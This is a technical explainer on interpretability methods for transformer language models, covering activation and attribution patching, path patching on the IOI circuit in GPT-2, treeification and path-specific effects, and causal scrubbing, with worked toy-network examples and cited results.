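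How much this matters varies widely by task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by both measures and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, so either direction gives nearly the same ranking. But it was 0.15 on IOI in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the Greater-Than task, where the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

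They also tested models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a small program into the weights of a transformer, and found almost no interaction in most of them. Researchers like compiled models because they know the correct circuit in advance. But recovering those circuits may not test a patching method on interactions as large as those in trained networks.

### Single heads on the IOI task

Results from GPT-2 small show where the disagreement comes from. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of each of the 144 attention heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Effects are in units of logit difference, and heads are ranked from most helpful to most harmful.

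| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
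| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the network, but its noising effect is about a ninth as large. Patching its clean output into a corrupted run supplies the right name to a network that has no other source for it. Corrupting that output in a clean run has less effect because the rest of the network makes up most of the difference. For head 9.6, the effect even changes sign. Corrupting it in a clean run improves the logit difference by almost half a point, although its own output favours the right name. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects would keep 9.6 near the top, but the sign of its effect would make it look harmful.

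The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Their denoising effects are close to zero, and almost all of their noising effect is interaction. This is partly because the repetition signal and the original names form an AND, and only the clean prompt supplies both. Suppose we copy head 3.0's clean output, which signals a repetition, into a run on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Even if later heads respond to the signal, the name movers have no "Mary" or "John" to copy, so the difference between those two logits hardly changes.

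Each ranking therefore misses a different part of the circuit. Suppose a researcher keeps the top 26 heads, the number in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The denoising ranking leaves out 8.6, which noising ranks first, and eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, all but 5.5. The noising ranking includes all nine but leaves out 9.6. It also places the four backup heads that behave most like name movers between ranks 15 and 128, while denoising places them between ranks 4 and 12.

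These are averages, and individual prompts vary a lot. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the denoising effect's standard deviation across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. With 1,000 pairs the means are still precise, but a researcher who tested a handful of prompts could easily get a different order.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Changing the corrupted prompt changes $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$, and therefore what a sweep can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. The next table applies some of them to the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", whose answer is the first name, "Mary".

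| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name repeats, and the answer's position | The two names and their order |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer | The answer's position, and that a name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | All the names | The answer's position, and that a name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and whether any repeats | The grammar of the sentence |

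As with the Merkel and Biden prompts, a sweep in either direction misses components that respond only to something in the last column. A component may also change while the things it works with do not. Nanda's 2023 post *Attribution Patching* treats a name mover's attention as an AND between a query, which carries information about the repeated name, and keys, which show where the names are. In the first row of the table, the keys are the same in both runs, so restoring the query alone can restore the answer even though the mechanism is an AND. In the last row, the keys change too, and restoring the query alone does not restore the answer.

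Two studies of the same heads can therefore disagree without either making a mistake. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tried symmetric token replacement, which exchanges tokens for others of the same kind and leaves a name repeated. The interaction nearly vanished and the two rankings almost matched. But all four induction heads then fell out of the top 26 by noising, including 5.5, which had ranked second with the three-name prompts. Those heads had been detectable only through their interaction, so a prompt pair chosen to make the two measures agree would have hidden them.

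Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring, because these show what each component tracks, and varied prompts for confirming a circuit. Nanda points out that if the logit difference is $+d$ on the clean prompt and $-d$ on the corrupted one, a patch that only damages the network can bring the logit difference to zero, which looks like 50% recovery.

### Interaction as information

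Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose reporting the interaction as a result in its own right. They argue against treating it as contamination and reporting only denoising effects, which don't include it, because on the IOI task this would discard the heads that detect the repetition. No other adjustment they consider works in every case.

The idea of mediated interaction comes from epidemiology. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give cases where the interaction corresponds to a known process. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. The inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so in their simplified account the inflammation causes cancer only while the reflux continues, which makes this a case of pure interaction. Radiation damage to the gonads is a case of pure mediation, because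 it causes infertility whether or not the radiation continues. The distinction matters to doctors because it separates reversible from irreversible damage.

The IOI heads partly support the analogy. The name movers and most of their backups have negative interactions. The heads that detect and pass on the repetition have positive interactions and small denoising effects, while the negative name movers have positive interactions and negative denoising effects. Sorting heads by interaction and denoising effect therefore reproduces much of the grouping that Wang and colleagues had worked out by other means.

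But the groups were known beforehand, and without them the sign of an interaction is only a rough guide. A positive interaction can mean that a head needs other heads to help, or that other heads partly undo the harm it does. To tell these apart, researchers have to swap several components together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also point out that GPT-2's IOI heads have unusually distinct roles. If many components shared a function, each interaction would mix several relationships and be much harder to interpret.

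Measuring both effects takes only one more patched run per component, because all components share the same clean and corrupted runs. A large gap between the two effects is a sign that the component's importance depends on the prompt pair, and that ranking components in only one direction may miss part of the mechanism.

### Attribution patching

Even one patched run per component becomes expensive in a large model. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. For denoising, the researcher runs both prompts, then makes one backward pass on the corrupted run to find how sensitive the output is to each activation. The estimate is

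$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla Y \cdot \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the component's clean value minus its corrupted value and $\nabla Y$ is the gradient of the output at the corrupted value. For noising, the gradient comes from the clean run. Nanda estimated that for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each one.

The gradient estimate can be exact even when components interact. In the toy network, the slope of the output with respect to $a$ is $1 + b$, which is 3 on the corrupted input and 6 on the clean one. Multiplying these slopes by the change of 3 in $a$ gives 9 and 18, which are the denoising and noising effects. The estimate fails when the output is nonlinear in the component being changed, because the gradient gives the slope only at the starting point.

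When an attention head splits its weight between two positions, for example, the weight on one is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. If an upstream patch moves that difference from −6 to +6, the weight rises from 0.002 to 0.998, but a small change from −6 would barely affect it because the curve is almost flat there.

| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
|---|---|
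| Exact patch | 0.995 |
| Attribution patching | 0.030 |
| With one second-order correction | 0.206 |
| With five smaller corrected steps | 0.991 |

Nanda found that the gradient-based approximation to patching worked well for the outputs of single heads in GPT-2 small and badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. The approximation is linear, so it tends to be less accurate for large patches. Normalization causes another problem for whole-stream patches, because the approximation assigns no effect to changes in the direction of the stream itself.

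Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error with a Taylor expansion:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

$\Delta$ is the exact effect, and $H$ is the Hessian of the output with respect to the patched activation. This formula pairs the component's change with itself, while the interaction formula, which also contains second derivatives of the output, pairs the component's change with the bypass's change.

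Some earlier fixes corrected only for curvature at the patched component, such as that of a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature lies downstream of the component. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

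Their own correction adds the quadratic term for the whole network. A second backward pass through $\nabla Y \cdot \delta$ gives the product $H\delta$ without building the full Hessian, which would be enormous. For large patches, they split $\delta$ into $K$ smaller steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$. The next table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

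| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

On IOI in GPT-2 and Llama, the corrected estimates come close to exact patching. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error, but five steps bring it below its uncorrected level. The estimates for factual recall hardly improve. Going from one step to five cuts the theoretical bound by a factor of 25, yet the measured error for Gemma-2-9B stays at 57%, so most of it probably has another source.

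The same second derivative can also flag doubtful estimates. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the quadratic term by that of the first-order estimate, and a ratio near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of previous-token head 4.11 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th. The head's ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved the head to 12th. On Pythia-410M, a ratio threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged were that far off.

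A second method avoids second derivatives. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, the estimates for many components have errors of the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the other components. On the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

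Errors also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error from earlier prompts and used it to reduce the error in the head's average effect on factual recall by 75% to 79%. These tests used Qwen models, so the results aren't directly comparable with the Gemma results above. The tests also patched components one at a time, and Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate individual effects do not ensure that a circuit is faithful when researchers intervene on its components together.

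## Holding intermediate components fixed to isolate a path

Swapping a component's output and recomputing everything downstream measures the combined effect of all paths out of that component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their IOI study, changes only the values sent along chosen paths and holds the other paths at their original values.

Pearl discusses an older example of the problem. A birth-control pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can cause clots too. The pill's total effect combines these two influences and depends on how many women would otherwise have become pregnant. Holding pregnancy fixed isolates the direct influence. The indirect influence is harder to isolate because there is no variable a researcher could hold fixed to block only the direct link.

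Pearl's solution is to set the value each recipient receives separately. For example, a firm could estimate how much a competitor's reaction matters by bluffing the competitor into believing that the firm has made a decision, while the firm's own agents ignore that decision. Similarly, in a neural network, a researcher can send a component's replacement value to one component that uses its output and the base value to the others.

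### Two routes out of one component

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the idea with a two-layer network that has skip connections:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The first layer, $f_0$, sends its output both to $f_1$ and directly to the final sum. Suppose $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$. On the base input 1, $f_0$ gives 2, $f_1$ receives 2 + 1 = 3 and gives 9, and the output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. On the source input 0, every value is 0.

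| What takes its source value | Calculation | Output | Drop from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_0$, for both its readers | (0 + 1)² + 0 + 1 | 2 | 10 |
| $f_0$, for $f_1$ only | (0 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 4 | 8 |
| $f_0$, for the final sum only | (2 + 1)² + 0 + 1 | 10 | 2 |
| $x$, for $f_1$ only | (2 + 0)² + 2 + 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Both inputs of $f_1$ | (0 + 0)² + 2 + 1 | 3 | 9 |

The drops for the two routes out of $f_0$, 8 and 2, add up to the 10 for replacing it everywhere, because the routes meet only in a sum. The drops for the two routes into $f_1$ are 8 and 5, which add up to 13, but replacing both inputs produces a drop of only 9. This is because (2 + 1)² = 4 + 4 + 1, and the middle 4 depends on both inputs. Replacing either input removes it, so the separate measurements count it twice.

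Isolating a route therefore does not make its effect independent of the other routes. Replacing what $f_0$ sends to $f_1$ has an effect of 8 when $f_1$ receives the base value of $x$, but an effect of 4 when it receives the source value. The difference of 4 is an interaction effect, this time between two routes.

### The four forward passes

Wang and colleagues measured how much one attention head, the sender, affects the output through a chosen receiver. The receiver is the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final residual stream. Their procedure takes four runs:

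1. Run the source prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the base prompt and store the activations.
3. Run the base prompt with the sender set to its source value and every other head frozen at its base value. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalizations, and record the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run the base prompt again, insert the recorded input at the receiver, and recompute everything downstream of it.

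The result is the logit difference in the fourth run compared with that of the unedited model. Wang and colleagues averaged this result over more than 200 prompt pairs, each with a three-name prompt as the source.

In the third run, the frozen heads block every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. In the fourth run, the sender and the heads between it and the receiver have their base values again, because the edit is downstream of them. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the fourth run only converts that stream into logits.

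The same steps work on the small network. With $f_0$ as the sender and the input of $f_1$ as the receiver, the third run records an input of 0 + 1 = 1. Replacing 3 with 1 gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the table.

This is a recursive interchange intervention, meaning that the inserted value comes from a run that already contains swaps. Let $b$ be the base input, $s$ the source input, $h$ the sender, $F$ the other heads and $r$ the receiver. The swaps in the third run are

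$$i = \mathrm{IntInv}(M, \langle s, b \rangle, \langle h, F \rangle),$$

which sets the sender to its source value and the other heads to their base values. The value to insert is then

$$r^* = \mathrm{Proj}_r(\mathrm{Solve}(M_{b \cup i})),$$

where $M_{b \cup i}$ is the network run on $b$ with those swaps in place. An ordinary interchange intervention would take the receiver's value from the full source run, $M_s$. In the small network, that would insert 0 instead of 1 and give an output of 3, because the source value of $x$ would enter along with that of $f_0$.

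The sender's value comes from a full source run, so it reflects every source component upstream of the sender. The procedure therefore isolates the link from sender to receiver, but not the routes into the sender.

### What counts as direct

Wang and colleagues froze only heads because they wanted to concentrate on attention, so a route from the sender through one or more MLPs to the receiver counted as direct. A name mover's "direct" effect on the logits therefore includes the effect of its output through later MLPs. GPT-2 small still did the task well after any single MLP except the first was knocked out, but it could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first were knocked out.

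Whether we recompute or freeze an MLP can change a head's measured direct effect a lot. If $f_0$ in the small network were a head and $f_1$ an MLP, the direct effect of $f_0$ on the output would be 10 with $f_1$ recomputed and 2 with $f_1$ frozen.

Later papers use "path patching" for several different operations. Barez and colleagues define it as replacing what travels along a single edge. They describe its use in ACDC, a 2023 method that searches for circuits automatically. ACDC moves backward from the output and removes every edge whose replacement changes the task measure by less than a threshold.

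*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) sets the sender to an average value and freezes all the receiver's other direct inputs, which takes three runs. It also tries averaging every direct input except one, because removing a single input may have little effect when others carry the same information. *APP* (2025) calls path patching one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, but describes it as replacing individual components' activations in a clean run, which is ordinary activation patching. Two "path patching" scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers froze the same components.

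### Tracing the IOI circuit backward

Wang and colleagues built most of their circuit by repeating the procedure, starting at the output and moving upstream. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver and found that replacing the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 at the last token sharply lowered the logit difference, while replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They called the first three heads name movers and the other two negative name movers.

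The result for 9.6 seems inconsistent with the previous section, where corrupting the head raised the logit difference by 0.47. The main difference is that the later heads could change in that experiment, while path patching froze them. The results are consistent if the later heads more than compensate for the loss of 9.6. Wang and colleagues did find that later name movers, backups and negative name movers depend on earlier ones.

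The second step was to find what directs the name movers' attention. The receivers were the name movers' queries, on the reasoning that the values mostly copy tokens and that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the S-inhibition heads, had large effects through the queries. Replacing the activations along this route for all four heads together shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" toward the first "John".

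Two duplicate token heads and two induction heads affected the output through the S-inhibition heads' values. Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, had weaker effects through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 had opposite effects through the keys and values, so swapping either whole head would have shown only its net effect. The last step used the induction heads' keys as receivers and identified the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. No head had a significant effect through the induction heads' queries.

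Even a direct effect depends on the state of the frozen components. After Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers, the direct effect of negative name mover 10.7 on the logits became positive. Freezing other heads prevents them from reacting to a change, but their frozen values still affect how the downstream computation processes that change.

Choosing several receivers at once also hides interactions between them. In the last run, each receiver gets its recorded input, so a change in one name mover cannot alter the patched query of a later one. Because of this, Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching, which recomputes later heads, to study what information the S-inhibition heads pass on.

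### Treeification

A sender and a receiver describe only one link. To test an explanation that involves many complete paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the network so that every path to the output starts from its own copy of the input. They call this treeification. Wherever several components read the same value, they copy the part of the network that computes it, once for each reader. The small network becomes

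$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

There are now two copies of $f_0$ and four copies of the input, one per path. When all four copies have the same value, the function equals the original network. Setting $x_3$ to the source value and the other three to the base value changes only the path through $f_0$ and $f_1$, and the output is 4. An explanation is a list of important paths. To test it, we keep the base input on those paths and give all other paths the source input. If the list is complete, the output should not change.

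The second row of the earlier table requires copies of $f_0$, because $f_1$ has to receive the value 0 while the final sum receives 2. In causal inference, a variable in this position is called a recanting witness, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that skip connections create one around every component of a transformer. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, since a patient cannot be both treated and untreated. But a researcher can run a network on both inputs and combine the stored values to compute what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, the effect that travels along a chosen set of paths.

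This method can require a lot of computation because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A path can go through or around each layer that has a skip connection, so $L$ such layers have $2^L$ paths. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of a layer's 12 heads or around them, and then through the MLP or around it. That makes 26 options per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths over 12 layers, without counting token positions or each head's queries, keys and values separately. The software avoids building all the copies. If all the unimportant paths share one source input, it can compute a repeated term such as $f_0(s)$ once and reuse it.

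Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have other reasons for using one source input, while causal scrubbing, which also treats a network as a tree, generally uses several. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later component averages their outputs. If the three share a source input, the average is a value the network could produce on a real input, but if each has a different source, the network may never produce that average.

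Sharing also lets opposite paths cancel. If $f_0(x) = -x$ and the output is $f_0(x) + x$, the output is always 0. Replacing either path alone changes the output, but replacing both with the same source leaves it at 0. An explanation may omit both paths even though each matters by itself. The cancellation may hold only on the inputs tested, so a good score on one dataset may not carry over to others.

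### The induction-head experiment

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test an existing explanation of induction heads. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a language model tends to predict "athan" because "athan" followed "N" earlier. In the simplest explanation, two heads continue the pattern A B … A with B. A previous token head records at B that A came before it. At the second A, an induction head uses this information to attend to B and predicts that B will come next.

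Their model was a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Head 0.0 was the previous token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads. For the test, they used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 texts that the model had not seen in training.

The output measure was the loss on each token, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. The baseline error came from replacing every path through the two induction heads, with random other texts as sources. The score for an explanation was

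$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute change in loss with the omitted paths replaced}}{\text{mean absolute change in loss at baseline}}.$$

Absolute values are needed here because replacing a path sometimes improves a prediction. In one article, "Newport Folk" appears before "Newport Jazz". The original model predicts "Folk" after the second "Newport", and weakening induction lowers its loss on "Jazz". Without absolute values, such improvements would offset increases in loss elsewhere and make the explanation look better than it is.

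| Paths kept | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The simplest explanation | 28.2% |
| Plus the same tokens by way of first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Plus a few preceding tokens | 55.2% |
| Plus direct information about B in head 1.5's keys | 73.5% |

In the simplest explanation, the induction heads' values get B directly from the embedding, their queries get the second A the same way, and their keys depend only on the previous token head. When these inputs were restricted one at a time, the explanation accounted for 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% of what the two heads were doing. When all three were restricted together, it accounted for only 28.2%.

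Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they write a transformed copy of the current token. Adding these routes in the second version raised the score for the values from 64.1% to 86.2% and for the queries from 48.7% to 72.6%. The induction heads evidently read the current token through first-layer heads as well as directly.

The score for the keys barely changed, reaching 55.8%. This version had also dropped tokens before A from the keys, which suggested that the model used them. Another first-layer head, 0.6, attends to several recent tokens, which would let the model match a longer sequence before copying what followed it. Adding routes for up to three recent tokens brought the total to 55.2%.

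Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens to find the remaining error. The patched model did worse on words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. On tokens where induction helps, the third version left an error of 0.219 out of 0.907, but on less common repeated tokens it left 0.777 out of 1.444. They proposed that head 1.5 also attends to earlier words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding words match, a simpler behavior they call parroting. Letting head 1.5's keys depend on B itself raised the total to 73.5%.

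The rising total is weak evidence by itself, because an explanation that keeps every path scores 100% by definition. The large gains from small, specific additions are stronger evidence, as are the failures, which pointed to a second behaviour in head 1.5.

The score also measures only whether the listed paths are sufficient. If the output is whatever the majority of several identical components produce, any list that contains a majority of them gets a perfect score, even if it leaves out others that do the same job.

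### Isolating one whole path

Patching an edge changes every path that contains it. In the small network, replacing what $x$ sends to $f_0$ costs 10, because the new output of $f_0$ goes both to $f_1$ and to the final sum. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate a single path from the input embedding to the logits by passing only the change along it. For a path through components $a$, $b$ and $c$, with normal inputs $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$, the changes are

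$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a),$$
$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b),$$
$$\Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c),$$

where $x'_a$ is the source input to $a$. Only the next component on the path receives each change, while all other readers get the original value. On the small network, the path through $f_0$ and $f_1$ has changes of −2 and then (3 − 2)² − 9 = −8, so it costs 8 and leaves out the 2 that $f_0$ sends directly to the output.

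To avoid testing every path, the search starts at the logits and works backward, extending a partial path only if its effect passes a threshold. This assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when two strong paths cancel where they enter a component. Replacing that component's output may then change nothing, and the search would discard both paths.

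The method found 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues also entered it in a benchmark that scores circuits by how well they perform. With source values, it scored 2.24 on IOI in GPT-2, close to edge patching's 2.30. In Qwen2.5 it scored 0.35, little better than a random circuit's 0.28. They attribute the low score to searching too few paths in a deeper model. Because the benchmark ranks edges, they had to score each edge by summing the scores of its paths, so the results are weak evidence on whether individual paths make better explanations.

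Brunello and colleagues leave the rest of the network in its base state. By contrast, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) uses an "isolate" operation to find which layers are enough to retrieve a fact. The operation gives the first layer on a path the clean embedding of the entity in question, feeds each chosen layer's output to the next chosen layer, and sets the layers between them to values from a corrupted run.

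The two approaches can give different answers, as noising and denoising do for single components. In the small network, removing the path through $f_0$ and $f_1$ from the base run lowers the output by 8, but restoring it alone in the source run adds only f₁(2 + 0) = 4. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, treat such numbers as samples from a larger set of possible effects. With $k$ paths, there are $2^{k-1}$ combinations of which other paths are replaced, and the path under study can have a different effect in each. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total fairly, is a weighted average of these effects. For the path through $f_0$ and $f_1$, it is 6.

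Computing that average directly is impossible for large networks. Liu and colleagues instead move the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value and add up, at every point, the product of the slopes along the path:

$$C = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0}\,\frac{dA^0}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

$A^l$ is the activation of the path's unit in layer $l$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the small network, with 0 as the baseline, the input to $f_1$ is $3\alpha$ and its slope is $6\alpha$, while $f_0$ has slope 2. The product of the slopes is $12\alpha$, which integrates to 6 and matches the Shapley value. The other three paths contribute 3, 2 and 1, so the four contributions add up to the total effect of 12. The two values also match in a toy network that Liu and colleagues analyse, though they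 do not claim this for all nonlinear networks.

They also developed a search that finds the strongest paths by keeping an upper bound on the strength of every unfinished path and always extending the one with the highest bound. It handled a 12-layer network with about $10^{28}$ paths on a laptop. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, they studied a neuron that was very active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the score for 3, because the strong effects along its downstream paths nearly cancelled out. A component can have large effects along individual paths even when its total effect is near zero. Their experiments cover image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, so they don't show how common such cancellation is in language models.

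### Testing an intermediate step on one route

Researchers can also use a single route to test whether a proposed intermediate result reaches the output. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to extract a digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. Another input, $D$, selects the digit, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

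For $N$ = 255, $B$ = 16 and $D$ = 1, dividing 255 by 16 and rounding down gives the answer, 15. Three separately trained models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases not seen in training.

The formula suggests that the models work in stages: they compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down, and take the remainder. Linear probes supported this explanation. At the token for $D$, they recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. But many of these quantities were also easy to recover before training, so the probes could not establish that the trained models used them.

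Darade and Thorat then replaced only what the output positions read from the $D$ token. They ran a second prompt, stored the keys and values at its $D$ token, and had the output positions read these instead of the originals at every layer. The $D$ token's residual stream and everything the other positions read kept their original values. Because the patch replaced keys and values together, it could not separate paths through the attention weights from paths through the values. Freezing the attention weights, as Tanyel and Ayvaz describe, would separate them.

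Each second prompt differed from the first in one input and had a different correct answer. If this route carried the quotient, which depends on both $N$ and $B$, a second prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ should change the answer. If it carried only the digit position, only a second prompt with a different $D$ should change it.

| What differed in the second prompt | Kept the original answer | Switched to the second prompt's answer |
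|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

So the output positions used the $D$ token for information about $D$, although probes could also read the quotient there. Patching only the second layer, the most sensitive one, switched 67.63% of answers, so the information about $D$ passes through more than one layer.

A route can also look unimportant when another route carries the same information. If the quotient also reached the output positions by another route, replacing it on this one might change nothing. Darade and Thorat partly addressed this by searching for a small set of attention routes that could do the task. The routes they found kept 93.40% accuracy and delivered $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the output positions mostly separately. The output positions may still compute the quotient once all three have arrived.

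## Causal scrubbing and the resampling of upstream inputs

Causal scrubbing tests both where information flows in a network and what each component does with it, while path patching tests only where it flows. A researcher writes down a hypothesis about how the network produces a behaviour, makes all the swaps that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, and checks whether the network still performs as well. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, introduced the method.

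### From the output back to the inputs

A scrubbing hypothesis consists of the network's graph of components, a high-level model, and an alignment that matches each high-level variable to one component. Researchers may rewrite the graph first, for example by splitting a head's output into two terms, as long as the new graph computes the same function on the dataset. Every arrow in the high-level model must exist between the matching components. The hypothesis needs no translation map, because the high-level model only determines which inputs are interchangeable.

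The graph usually includes the correct label and the loss, so its output is the loss on one example. To compute one scrubbed output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset. It supplies the label.
2. Start at the output. For each component it reads that the hypothesis includes, draw another input at random from those that give the matching high-level variable the same value.
3. Treat the new input as the reference for that component, and repeat the process for the components it reads, until the recursion reaches the network's input.
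4. If a component also reads others that the hypothesis leaves out, draw one input without restrictions and take all their values from an ordinary run on it.
5. Compute each component from the values collected for it, ending with the output.

The average over many such samples is the scrubbed loss.

### An example with one irrelevant feature

Redwood Research illustrates the procedure with a network that reads three numbers. The label is True if either of the first two numbers exceeds 3. Components $A$, $B$ and $C$ each read all three numbers, and $D$ combines their outputs into an answer. Under the hypothesis, $A$ checks whether the first number exceeds 3, $B$ checks the second, $D$ outputs True if either check succeeds, and the third number and $C$ are irrelevant.

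| Draw for | Condition | Input drawn | What the network uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference | None | (5, 6, 7) | The label, True |
| $D$ | One of the first two numbers exceeds 3 | (8, 0, 4) | Nothing directly |
| $A$ | First number exceeds 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (6, 2, 9) | 6 as the first number |
| $A$'s other inputs | None | (4, 1, 2) | 1 and 2 |
| $B$ | Second number is at most 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (1, 3, 5) | 3 as the second number |
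| $B$'s other inputs | None | (9, 5, 8) | 9 and 8 |
| $C$ | None | (2, 7, 1) | All three numbers |

So $A$ runs on (6, 1, 2), $B$ on (9, 3, 8) and $C$ on (2, 7, 1). If the hypothesis is right, $A$ gives True, $B$ gives False and $D$ still gives True, which matches the label. Both $A$ and $B$ give True on the reference input, but only $A$ does in the scrubbed run. Causal scrubbing allows this because $D$'s variable has the same value in both cases.

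Suppose $A$ actually checks whether the first number exceeds 6. The unedited network still answers correctly on (5, 6, 7) because $B$ gives True. But in the scrubbed run, both $A$ and $B$ give False, so the answer is wrong and the loss rises. The loss could also rise if $A$ used the second number or if $D$ used $C$.

### How this differs from an interchange intervention

In an ordinary interchange intervention on the same network, a researcher might use (8, 0, 4) as the base and copy $A$ from a run on (1, 9, 2). According to the high-level model, the answer should change from True to False, and the researcher checks whether it does. Scrubbing never makes this swap, because the two inputs give $A$'s variable different values. It makes only swaps that should preserve the behaviour, so the researcher never has to compare the network's output with the high-level model's.

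This makes scrubbing poor at detecting hypotheses that include too much. If $A$ has no influence on $D$, an interchange intervention can reveal this because the predicted change does not happen, whereas scrubbing only replaces one irrelevant value with another.

An ordinary swap takes $A$'s value from one full source run, so all three numbers behind it change together. Causal scrubbing instead uses the hypothesis to determine which upstream inputs vary together. In this example, $A$'s first number comes from one input and its other two from another, and $B$ gets a separate mixture.

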